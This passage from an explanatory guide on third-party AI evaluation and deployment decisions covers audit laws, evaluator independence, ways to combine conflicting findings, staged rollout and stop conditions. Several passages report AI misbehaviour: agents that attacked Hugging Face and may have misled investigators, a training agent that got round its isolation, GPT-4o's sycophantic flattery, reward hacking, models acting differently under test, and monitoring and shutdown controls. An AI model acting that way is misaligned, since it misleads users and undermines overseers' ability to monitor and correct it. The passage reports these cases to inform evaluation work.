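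The broad reading has a reasonable purpose, since the Act is meant to respect scientific freedom and not to undermine research. If every internal run of a model counted as a release, the exemption would protect very little of what a commercial laboratory does. A workable rule might distinguish experiments on a model from internal use of the model for the company's ordinary work. Some cases would still be hard to classify, such as an agent that helps train its successor.

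The broad reading is also somewhat at odds with another part of the law. According to the European Commission, a developer has to report a model once it knows that the model will be among the most advanced, so at least one duty can begin before release. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a developer can't be sure which of its tests a regulator may inspect. A hospital buying a released model has less reason to worry, because the exemption no longer applies to that model.

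### California's two laws

While the EU has given a regulator power to inspect models, California has focused on who may inspect them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. Senate Bill 813 provides for independent verification organisations, which would assess the risks of AI models and systems. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
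| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 takes effect |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for California's Government Operations Agency to take its first required steps to select and regulate verification organisations |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the agency to set up the auditor registry; from this date unregistered people may not conduct covered audits |

SB 813 is voluntary. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as a flexible framework. Organisations designated under it must show expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. Each must also report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting at least a year after its designation.

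AB 1405 binds auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The registry determines who may conduct such an audit but does not require companies to have one. A developer could therefore sell a chatbot in California in 2029 without any verification organisation having examined it.

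McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argues that AI needs effective guardrails and that the federal government is unable or unwilling to provide them. Several AI safety groups supported the bill, and so did OpenAI, which also asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further by proposing that the most powerful models undergo compulsory outside testing, as aircraft do, and that any model that failed be blocked from release. SB 813's voluntary scheme therefore requires less than at least one leading developer said it would accept.

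The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. That is a fair concern for a small vendor, which might have to pay for a different audit in every state. It applies less to a voluntary scheme, at least until insurers or public buyers start asking for the certificate.

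A version of SB 813 considered in July would have created a seven-member commission to set the standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that version, *SB 813* (2026), lists seats for two businesses, an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the state's accountancy board and its attorney general. The final law instead gives the job to an existing agency, which must convene working groups to hear from stakeholders, so workers and civil society will be consulted about the standards rather than help set them.

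The legislature also dropped a clause that would have helped developers in court. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's earlier versions, shows that certification would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. A patient harmed by a certified chatbot would have had to overcome that presumption to win damages. The clause would have given developers a strong reason both to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier.

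### The UK's market for assurance

Britain has tried to increase the number of capable evaluators. In September 2025, under a Labour government, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a policy paper on firms that check whether AI systems are trustworthy. According to the roadmap, the UK's AI assurance market has 524 companies, which together added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Firms that check other companies' systems make up a relatively small part of that market.

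The department hoped the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to AI adoption. That would take growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. But market size measures economic activity, and audits in a large market could still be poor. If the developer chooses the auditor and nobody checks the auditor's work, competition may reward the least rigorous firm.

The three approaches address different problems, so a country could use all three. The EU's powers help when a company refuses access, California's registry helps when buyers can't tell which auditors are competent, and the UK's roadmap helps when there are too few auditors to hire.

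### How New York's audit law left practice largely unchanged

Legally required audits do not help if they examine the wrong things or if companies can decide that the law does not apply to them. New York City's law on automated hiring tools is an example. Employers who use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and they must publish the results and notify applicants.

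For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers may not have been breaking the law, which covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors. The employer decides whether its tool meets this definition and does not have to publish that decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one outside the law's scope or is ignoring the law.

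If the rail operator were in New York, it could argue that its screeners treat the ranking as one factor among several. That might be true of its written policy even if the screeners read only the top 30 applications. The law would then require no audit, although no screener would read the application ranked fortieth.

The published audits also can't show how fair hiring tools are in general, because an employer that expected a bad result could have decided that its tool was out of scope.

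*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, uses the law as an example of audits scoped too narrowly to change employers' behaviour. The center wants outside assessment done well but warns that a badly built system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. California's abandoned presumption of reasonable care could have protected companies in this way.

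A city could fix part of the problem cheaply by requiring employers to publish a short explanation whenever they decide a hiring tool is out of scope. Inspectors could then check a sample of these against the software's logs. Fixing the content of the audits would be harder, because people would first have to say which harms matter to them.

### Who pays

An evaluator can be competent and have a well-defined scope but still depend on the company it is testing. METR's inquiry into the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face is a recent example. The investigators used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, and The Next Web, citing TIME, reports that OpenAI provided the credits for free. The work took six days instead of the planned two. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents.

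That is about $330 for each agent and more than five times what METR paid the programmers in its first productivity trial. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their list price, but a small charity or a city council would have had to pay the full price.

A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to or deliberately misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI for the reading. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, whom the EU's scientific panel has nominated as its chair, said the field was using "unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time".

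None of this shows that METR's conclusions were wrong, and admitting these doubts makes an evaluator more credible. The free credits may be less of a problem than the choice of model to read the messages. An evaluator can change that choice by having another developer's model read the same messages, and people could check some of them.

If people read 600 randomly chosen messages and found nothing important that the model had missed, they could be fairly confident that it had missed something important in fewer than 0.5% of all messages. But 0.5% of 70,000 messages is 350, which is plenty for a few agents to plan something. People would also need to read the messages around the most suspicious events, regardless of how the model had interpreted them.

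Money can influence evaluators less directly. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a hypothetical evaluator who once held shares in the company he is testing and gets a generous job offer from it during the test. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 would miss this because its employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. AEF-1 also allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The EU's rules for appointed experts are stricter about past ties, covering contracts from at least the previous 12 months.

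### Who grants access and who may publish

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies said they would let outside organisations work inside their companies as "embedded" evaluators. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations responded with a list of conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The table lists three of these conditions alongside problems they might not prevent.

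| Question | Condition in the letter | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | No payment that depends on the findings, and funding that survives an unflattering report | The evaluator's donors may have money in AI companies |
| Who grants access? | The same access as senior staff who do comparable work | An evaluator that hopes to return next year may soften this year's report |
| Who may publish? | The evaluator keeps editorial control, and the company can ask for redactions only for specified reasons and a limited time | Readers may get a conclusion without the evidence for it |

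OpenAI signed its first such agreements on 16 November with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo. A team of six will spend four months inside the company and publish two reports. The team will examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers.

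OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

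These terms are better than silence because readers will at least know where the gaps are. But an employee's account is often the only evidence of an informal practice, such as staff ignoring an alarm. Mowshowitz considers the evaluators credible and welcomes the agreements, but points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

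One of the four, Goodfire, may not be an independent evaluator in the usual sense. It will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could make the models safer, but it would be a mistake to count it as an outside check on their safety.

### Whether outsiders can work without the developer's help

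A developer's promise of access does not prove that its system is safe, though people can easily mistake it for proof. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes the two and examines how to ensure that access produces useful results. Even an evaluator with a desk and a staff pass at the company may test the wrong claim, use a weak method or run out of time.

OpenAI's criteria for a good evaluation report are a reasonable start. The company wants reports to specify the claim the test was designed to examine and the evidence that the result is valid. For example, evaluators should explain how they checked for reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Readers also need to know which version of the model the evaluators tested, what they asked for and didn't get, and who paid for the evaluation.

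Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving external evaluators deep access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model is running. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which is easier to detect with access to its internal workings.

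Apollo has an interest in this argument, because it is one of the organisations that developers would hire or admit. Still, it is hard to dispute its first point, that nobody can find out what a model did during training by questioning the finished product.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of leading developers, gives outsiders a smaller part. It treats their assessments as a supplement to internal ones "where appropriate", useful for confirming a company's claims and adding expertise. But if the company decides when an outside check is appropriate, it can avoid outside checks of the claims it is least sure about.

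For many deployment questions, outsiders need much less help. In 2020 ordinary Twitter users, who could see only the cropped pictures, noticed that Twitter's cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men. Twitter later confirmed the bias with its own tests. Bean and colleagues watched people use chatbots and found that the users did badly, which access to the models' weights would not have revealed.

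The clinic's evaluator can work outside the developer's office, but it needs the exact version that patients will use, a record of their conversations, notice of any update and permission to publish its findings. The clinic can ask for all of these before it signs the contract, when the vendor has most reason to agree. If the clinic pays the evaluator, it could suppress a bad report as easily as a vendor could, so it should agree at the outset that the patient panel will receive the full results at the same time as the managers.

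## Reaching a decision and revisiting it after launch

The clinic's managers and patient panel now have the same results, but they may still disagree about what to do. Suppose waiting times fell, calls to the front desk rose, and the evaluator found two emergencies that the chatbot missed. Even though everyone accepts these findings, the decision to launch depends on how the clinic combines them. If the clinic chooses its method after seeing the results, it can usually find one that gives the answer it wanted.

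### Four ways to combine conflicting findings

| Method | How it works | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Multiply each group's result by a weight, then add them up | Losses are small and reversible, and the organisation can make up for them | One group's large gain can hide another's serious loss |
| Minimum level for every group | Reject the system if any group's result falls below a set floor | The people who lose cannot avoid the system | A noisy measurement of one small group can block a good system |
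| Veto | Let a named group stop the launch | Harm could be severe or irreversible, and the tests may have missed it | A few people decide for many |
| Deliberation with recorded dissent | Discuss the findings, have a named person decide, and write down the objections | The findings have no common scale, or some are hard to put into numbers | It takes time, and confident speakers can dominate |

A launch can be blocked by a floor, which is a minimum score that anyone can check. People with a veto can also block it, even over a problem that nobody thought to measure.

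#### A weighted sum that points both ways

In Mondal and Bhardwaj's invented example, the coding assistant DevAssist has a utility of +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. Suppose the company's 5,000 engineers are 3,000 seniors, 1,700 juniors and 300 security reviewers. Weighting each group by headcount gives

0.60 × 0.4 + 0.34 × (−0.3) + 0.06 × (−0.5) = 0.108,

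so the company should deploy DevAssist. Weighting the three groups equally gives

(0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5) / 3 = −0.133,

so it should not. Headcount treats every engineer alike, which leaves security review with 6% of the weight. Equal weights treat every kind of work alike, which makes one security reviewer count as much as ten seniors. Neither is a technical error, and the measurements can't show which is right.

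Both totals also assume that scores are comparable between groups, so that a change of 0.1 matters as much in security review as in a senior engineer's work. That is a strong assumption for a scale with no natural unit. If a point of loss in security review mattered k times as much as a point elsewhere, the headcount total would be 0.138 − 0.03k, which is negative when k is above 4.6. A company whose software handles payments might well think a missed vulnerability matters that much more, and its customers, who aren't included in the headcount, would probably agree.

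The company can make the assumption visible by asking people from every group how many saved hours would make up for one extra vulnerability. If their answers differ widely, a single total would hide that disagreement.

With a floor of −0.2 for every group, DevAssist fails under either set of weights, because juniors and security review both fall below it. Floors also require less agreement about scales, because the company could set each one in the group's own units. For example, it could allow juniors to lose no more than five percentage points of unassisted skill without deciding what those points are worth in seniors' time.

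Floors are sensitive to noise, however. If 30 security reviewers took part in the trial, an estimate of −0.15 might have a margin of error of 0.1, so the true value could be below the floor. The company could require the whole range to clear the floor, as READY does for reliability targets, or it could collect more data.

A project can continue after missing a minimum requirement. But even a rollout limited to senior developers would have to meet the security minimum, because someone would still need to review the extra code they produce.

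#### Using the methods together

An organisation can combine methods. The clinic could give its patient panel a veto over missed emergencies, set a floor for each group of patients, and use a weighted sum only to choose between chatbots that pass both. It could then reserve deliberation for findings such as a nurse's impression that patients hide having ignored the chatbot's advice.

Participants should write down their views before they meet, because the most senior person's opinion tends to shape everyone else's. The chair can then separate disagreements about facts, which another test might settle, from disagreements about acceptable risk. After the decision, anyone who objects should record what they expect to go wrong in terms the clinic can check later, such as "older patients will stop ringing even when they need to" rather than "I don't like the tone".

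CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends involving stakeholders in a final review and sign-off, particularly if their input led to significant changes. The organisation deploying the system should decide beforehand what happens if stakeholders refuse to sign. If the launch would go ahead without their approval, signing only records their opinion, and they should know that when they sign.

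### Disagreements about false alarms

Some disputes that seem to be about accuracy are really about how many false alarms one true case is worth. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a measure called net benefit that makes this explicit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p).

TP is the number of true cases a tool finds, FP is the number of false alarms, n is the number of people it assesses, and p is the risk at which a person would want action. Someone who would want an urgent appointment at a 5% risk of serious illness accepts 19 unnecessary appointments for each necessary one, so a false alarm counts 1/19 as much as a true case. Someone who would want one only at a 20% risk accepts four, so a false alarm counts a quarter as much.

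Suppose the clinic is comparing two tools that flag patients for urgent appointments. Per 1,000 patients, tool A finds 80 true cases and raises 200 false alarms, while tool B finds 60 and raises 50.

| Risk at which a person wants action | False alarms worth one true case | Tool A | Tool B | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.069 | 0.057 | A |
| About 12% | 7.5 | 0.053 | 0.053 | Neither |
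| 20% | 4 | 0.030 | 0.048 | B |

A score of 0.069 is as good as finding 69 true cases per 1,000 with no false alarms. The preference switches near 12% because A finds 20 more cases than B but also produces 150 more false alarms, or 7.5 for each extra case.

A patient who lives alone might want action at 5%, and a manager with few urgent appointments might prefer 20%. Both can be right about the tools' accuracy and still choose different tools. Stakeholders also don't need to agree on an exact figure. If everyone on the patient panel wants action somewhere between 4% and 10%, tool A is better for all of them, and the panel can spend its time on something else.

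Evaluators should also compare both tools with simpler policies. If 100 of the 1,000 patients are seriously ill, someone who would want action at a risk below about 3% would do better if the clinic saw everyone urgently than if it used either tool. If a tool reports a risk instead of a yes or no, evaluators have to recount its true cases and false alarms for each value of p, since each value would flag different patients.

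Net benefit treats all true cases as equally serious, so A's extra 20 could be mild. It also doesn't specify whose p to use. The patient bears the risk of a missed illness, but an unnecessary urgent appointment delays another patient's appointment.

### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

Combining findings is hardest when some of the evidence is precise and some is vague. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

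OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

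The users' approval was probably weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings would tend to get more of them in the tests too, whether or not its advice had improved.

The programmer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the hands-on checks. He is right about the outcome, but the decision was harder than that suggests. The testers had not reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Many harmless updates could also seem "slightly off", so a company that cancelled a release whenever someone felt that way would release very little.

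But OpenAI could also have waited a few days. Vague unease is a good reason to run another test, even if it is a poor reason to cancel a launch. The testers could have used the time to write prompts to find out what was bothering them, such as messages from someone who describes a rash plan and asks for approval.

By Sunday, three days after it began releasing the update, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

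It also changed its rules so that problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, could block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and despite good A/B test results. This replaced something close to a weighted sum, in which popularity could offset poor behaviour, with a minimum standard for behaviour.

### Developers' release reviews and safety cases

OpenAI has since divided its reviews into stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

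| Stage | How people use the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | The model's own good behaviour, classifiers that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside use it | Good behaviour, classifiers, and investigation afterwards |

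Internal deployment is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. Before allowing it, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around security restrictions. It also replays records of its employees' past coding work to see how the model tends to behave. Before external deployment, it reviews the alerts its monitoring raised while staff used the model. The most capable models also undergo outside testing.

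The clinic could take a similar step by having staff use a chatbot before patients do. This would show much about the software but little about how worried patients describe their symptoms.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders, may check the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the group reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises on whether to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can reject that advice under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of the same month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

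OpenAI has delayed releases at least twice in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports the first delay, which affected GPT-6 Astra. In September the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, including whether it stayed within what users had authorised. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects responses from researchers, who mostly approved. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also asked for independent oversight, because outsiders could not tell how OpenAI had made the decision. Both delays show that the company will sometimes act on its own tests, but an outside audit would help establish how often it overlooks a problem.

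#### Arguing that a system is safe

Test results support a launch only as part of an argument, which a safety case sets out in full. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured and evidence-based arguments about risk, which other safety-critical industries already use. OpenAI says it is building towards them and accepts that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. But it thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

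A safety case for the clinic might start from the claim that patients with an emergency are no worse off using the chatbot than phoning the front desk. Four smaller claims would have to support it:

- the chatbot recognises an emergency when it has the relevant facts;
- patients give it those facts, or it asks for them;
- patients understand the advice and follow it;
- staff notice when any of this fails.

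The developer's exam score is relevant only to the first claim. In the UK chatbot study, the second and third claims often failed even though the models could produce the correct answer. Listing the claims separately makes such a gap easy to see.

It also shows how doubts add up. If the four claims are independent and the clinic is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 81% sure that all of them are true. More exam questions would hardly change that figure, but watching patients use the chatbot might.

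### Staged rollout

Even a careful review misses problems, so the next decision is how many people to expose to the system at once. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to businesses first in September 2026 so that they could deal with vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company was cautious because the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The early stage gave defenders a head start in this case, but the purpose of a limited release is more often to find failures while they can affect only a few people.

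Jabbour and colleagues suggest shadowing studies, in which evaluators can see a system's output but nobody acts on it. The clinic could run the chatbot on messages that patients have already sent and have nurses compare its replies with what staff told the patients. The clinic could then expand the chatbot's use in stages. The numbers below are illustrative. The last column gives the highest rate of serious failures that would still be plausible, with 95% confidence, if nurses saw none.

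| Stage | Who sees the chatbot's replies | Conversations | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Nurses only | 300 | 1% |
| Supervised | Patients, after a nurse approves each reply | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Limited | One patient in ten | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Full | All patients who choose to use it | No limit | Depends on monitoring |

These figures are optimistic for missed emergencies, because only conversations that involve an emergency can reveal them. If 2% of conversations do, 3,000 conversations include about 60 emergencies, and a system that catches all 60 could still have a true miss rate of up to 5%. Staged rollout therefore can't replace tests with planted emergencies. The clinic also has to look for failures at every stage. Nobody would read every conversation in the limited stage, so "no failures" might mean only that nobody noticed any.

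### Stop conditions

The clinic should decide what would make it stop before it launches, for the same reason that it should set its targets before testing. After launch, managers will have announced the project and staff will have changed their routines, so the same bad result may seem easier to explain away. A useful stop condition names the measurement, the level, the person who can act and what must happen before the chatbot returns. The clinic might adopt these:

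- If the chatbot tells one patient with an emergency to stay at home, the duty nurse switches it off until two clinicians have reviewed the case.
- If calls to the front desk are more than 30% above normal for two weeks running, the practice manager stops offering it to new patients.
- If the conversation logs are unavailable for a day, it goes offline until they return.

The second condition requires two weeks because calls vary for many reasons. If a weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 weeks is 46%. Requiring two bad weeks in a row cuts that to about 3%. The clinic shouldn't wait for a second missed emergency, because waiting could do much more harm than a needless pause.

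The third condition resembles a feature of OpenAI's controls. 日本時事新聞 reports that a central system called Control Room can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, regardless of what individual researchers have written into their programs. The output also stops if Control Room fails. A clinic can get a similar benefit by making sure it can replace the chatbot with a phone number without asking the vendor.

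A fast switch is useful only if someone is ready to use it. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's training agents got round its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped after two and a half hours. An organisation can shorten such a delay by letting staff pause the work first and investigate afterwards.

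Monitoring also costs money. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% more computing. If the clinic had 4,000 conversations a month and a nurse spent three minutes reading each one in a random 5% sample, the reading would take ten hours a month. The clinic should include those hours when it works out what the chatbot saves.

### Complaints and what they miss

Monitoring finds problems the organisation knows to look for, and complaints can reveal others. But the people who complain are not typical of everyone affected. If only one harmed patient in 20 complains, ten complaints may represent 200 harmed patients. A fall in complaints could mean that the chatbot has improved or that people have given up on it.

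Some affected people can't complain because they don't know how their case was handled. The rail applicant in fortieth place receives an ordinary rejection and never learns that no screener opened her application. To complain, she needs the operator to tell her about the ranking and give her a way to ask for a person to review her application. The operator should also check a random sample of rejected applications, because the people with the strongest grounds for complaint may not know enough to make one.

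A complaints channel needs to accept reports from people who never used the system, such as a patient's daughter or the receptionist who took her call. It should be available in the languages patients speak, and not only through the chatbot. Someone has to reply by a set date and state what the clinic changed. Similarly, any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

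### Re-evaluation after an update

An approval applies to the system the evaluators tested. The vendor may later change the model, the clinic may change its instructions, or a different group of patients may start using the system. OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively, so the tone of a service that an organisation had built on ChatGPT could have changed without warning. OpenAI concluded that no launch is small. Buyers can ask for notice of updates and for the right to stay on the old version while they test the new one.

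An average score is a poor test of an update because it can hide new failures. Suppose the clinic runs 500 cases on both versions, and the pass rate rises from 95% to 96%. The net gain is five cases, but the new version might have fixed 25 failures and introduced 20 others. Nurses who know where the old version fails would not know to watch for the new failures. The evaluators should therefore list the cases that changed from pass to fail and have clinicians read each one.

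They should also write new cases each time. Training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause, so the improvement has to appear on other tests as well. Barez makes this point about the model that OpenAI held back.

Sometimes the evidence changes even though the model stays the same. On 22 September, 19 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. The correction is recorded in the change log of Astra's system card, the document that reports the model's test results (OpenAI, 2026). A clinic that had used the old scores in its decision would need to check whether the correction mattered.

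### Turning community concerns into lasting tests

Updates can also undo changes that people fought for. A patient panel might persuade a vendor to fix a problem in March, and an update in June might reintroduce the problem after the panel has stopped meeting. To prevent this, Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a Participation Ledger, a structured record that links what people contributed to what changed in the system and to tests that anyone can repeat.

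Suppose a patient reports that the chatbot recognises "chest pain" but not "my chest feels heavy". The report would go through the ledger in four steps.

1. The clinic records the report as a contribution, along with the patient's consent, any payment and limits on how others may use it.
2. Evaluators turn it into a test with a fixed input, an expected result and a way of scoring. The input might be 20 messages in patients' own words, and a nurse would check whether each reply urges emergency care.
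3. The vendor changes the system, and the clinic records which contribution led to the change.
4. Evaluators run the test before and after the change, then again on every later version.

Mushkani adds capability vouchers and participation credits. A voucher lets an authorised community representative ask for a pause in one function, or require the function to pass certain tests before it returns. Credits record when a contributed test proves useful, for example by catching a fault in an update, so that the organisation can pay the people who contributed it.

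A voucher works only on what the adopting organisation controls. The clinic could build it into its software settings or its contract, but this wouldn't affect the vendor's other customers. The ledger also records what the system's maintainers say they changed and why, and their explanation may be wrong.

Mushkani reviewed documents from four urban projects. Three described how they recruited participants in enough detail to fill in a ledger entry, but only one described pay in that much detail, and none fully linked particular contributions to particular changes. The ledger is still a design. Mushkani checked that a computer can validate sample entries but does not report any long-term use by a public body, so nobody knows whether the ledger would give communities more influence.

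It could also do harm. A detailed record of who complained could help someone punish them, and people might submit poor tests to earn credits. A record that nobody can quietly rewrite also makes it harder for someone to withdraw. Mushkani suggests using pseudonyms, storing references instead of the original material where possible, and capping credits.

Some objections can't be turned into tests, such as the view of Amsterdam's Participation Council that using an algorithm on welfare applicants was disproportionate. A ledger should record these as open disagreements, so that nobody mistakes passing every test for the community's consent.

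### What to write down

Public records of AI tests are often too incomplete to support a decision. *Evaluation Cards* analyses about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time.

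A deployment record has to include the organisation's reasons for accepting the results as well as the test settings, because a later reader will want to know both. The clinic's record might contain the example entries below.

| What to record | The clinic's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Advises adults on whether to come in; not for children or repeat prescriptions |
| Exact system | Model version, instructions, safeguards and the rule for when a nurse reviews a reply |
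| Who took part | Roles, how the clinic found them, what it paid them, and which groups it failed to reach |
| Criteria | Each pass level, who set it, and the date, which should be earlier than the first result |
| Results | Figures for each group with their uncertainty, including tests that failed or never finished |
| How the findings were combined | Patient panel's veto on missed emergencies, then a floor for each patient group |
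| Decision | Approved for one patient in ten, with the name of the manager who answers for it |
| Dissent | A nurse expects older patients to stop ringing; the clinic will compare their calls each month |
| After launch | Stop conditions, complaints contact, and the changes that require a new test |
| History | Corrections and updates, with the old entries still readable |
| Expiry | The approval ends after 12 months unless the clinic renews it |

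One record can serve several kinds of reader if it is presented differently to each. *Evaluation Cards* shows the same data in one form for researchers and another for policy readers. The clinic could give the evaluator the full record and give patients a single page on what the chatbot does, how often it missed an emergency and how to complain.

The dissent entry is easy to leave out because the decision has already gone against the objector. The entry should include a date for someone to check whether the objector was right. If the nurse's prediction comes true, the clinic will already have the figures to show it. If it doesn't, she may have less reason to object when the clinic proposes offering the chatbot to everyone.

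The expiry date means that the managers have to show that the chatbot should stay in use. Without it, a worried nurse would have to persuade them to withdraw a chatbot that everyone is used to.
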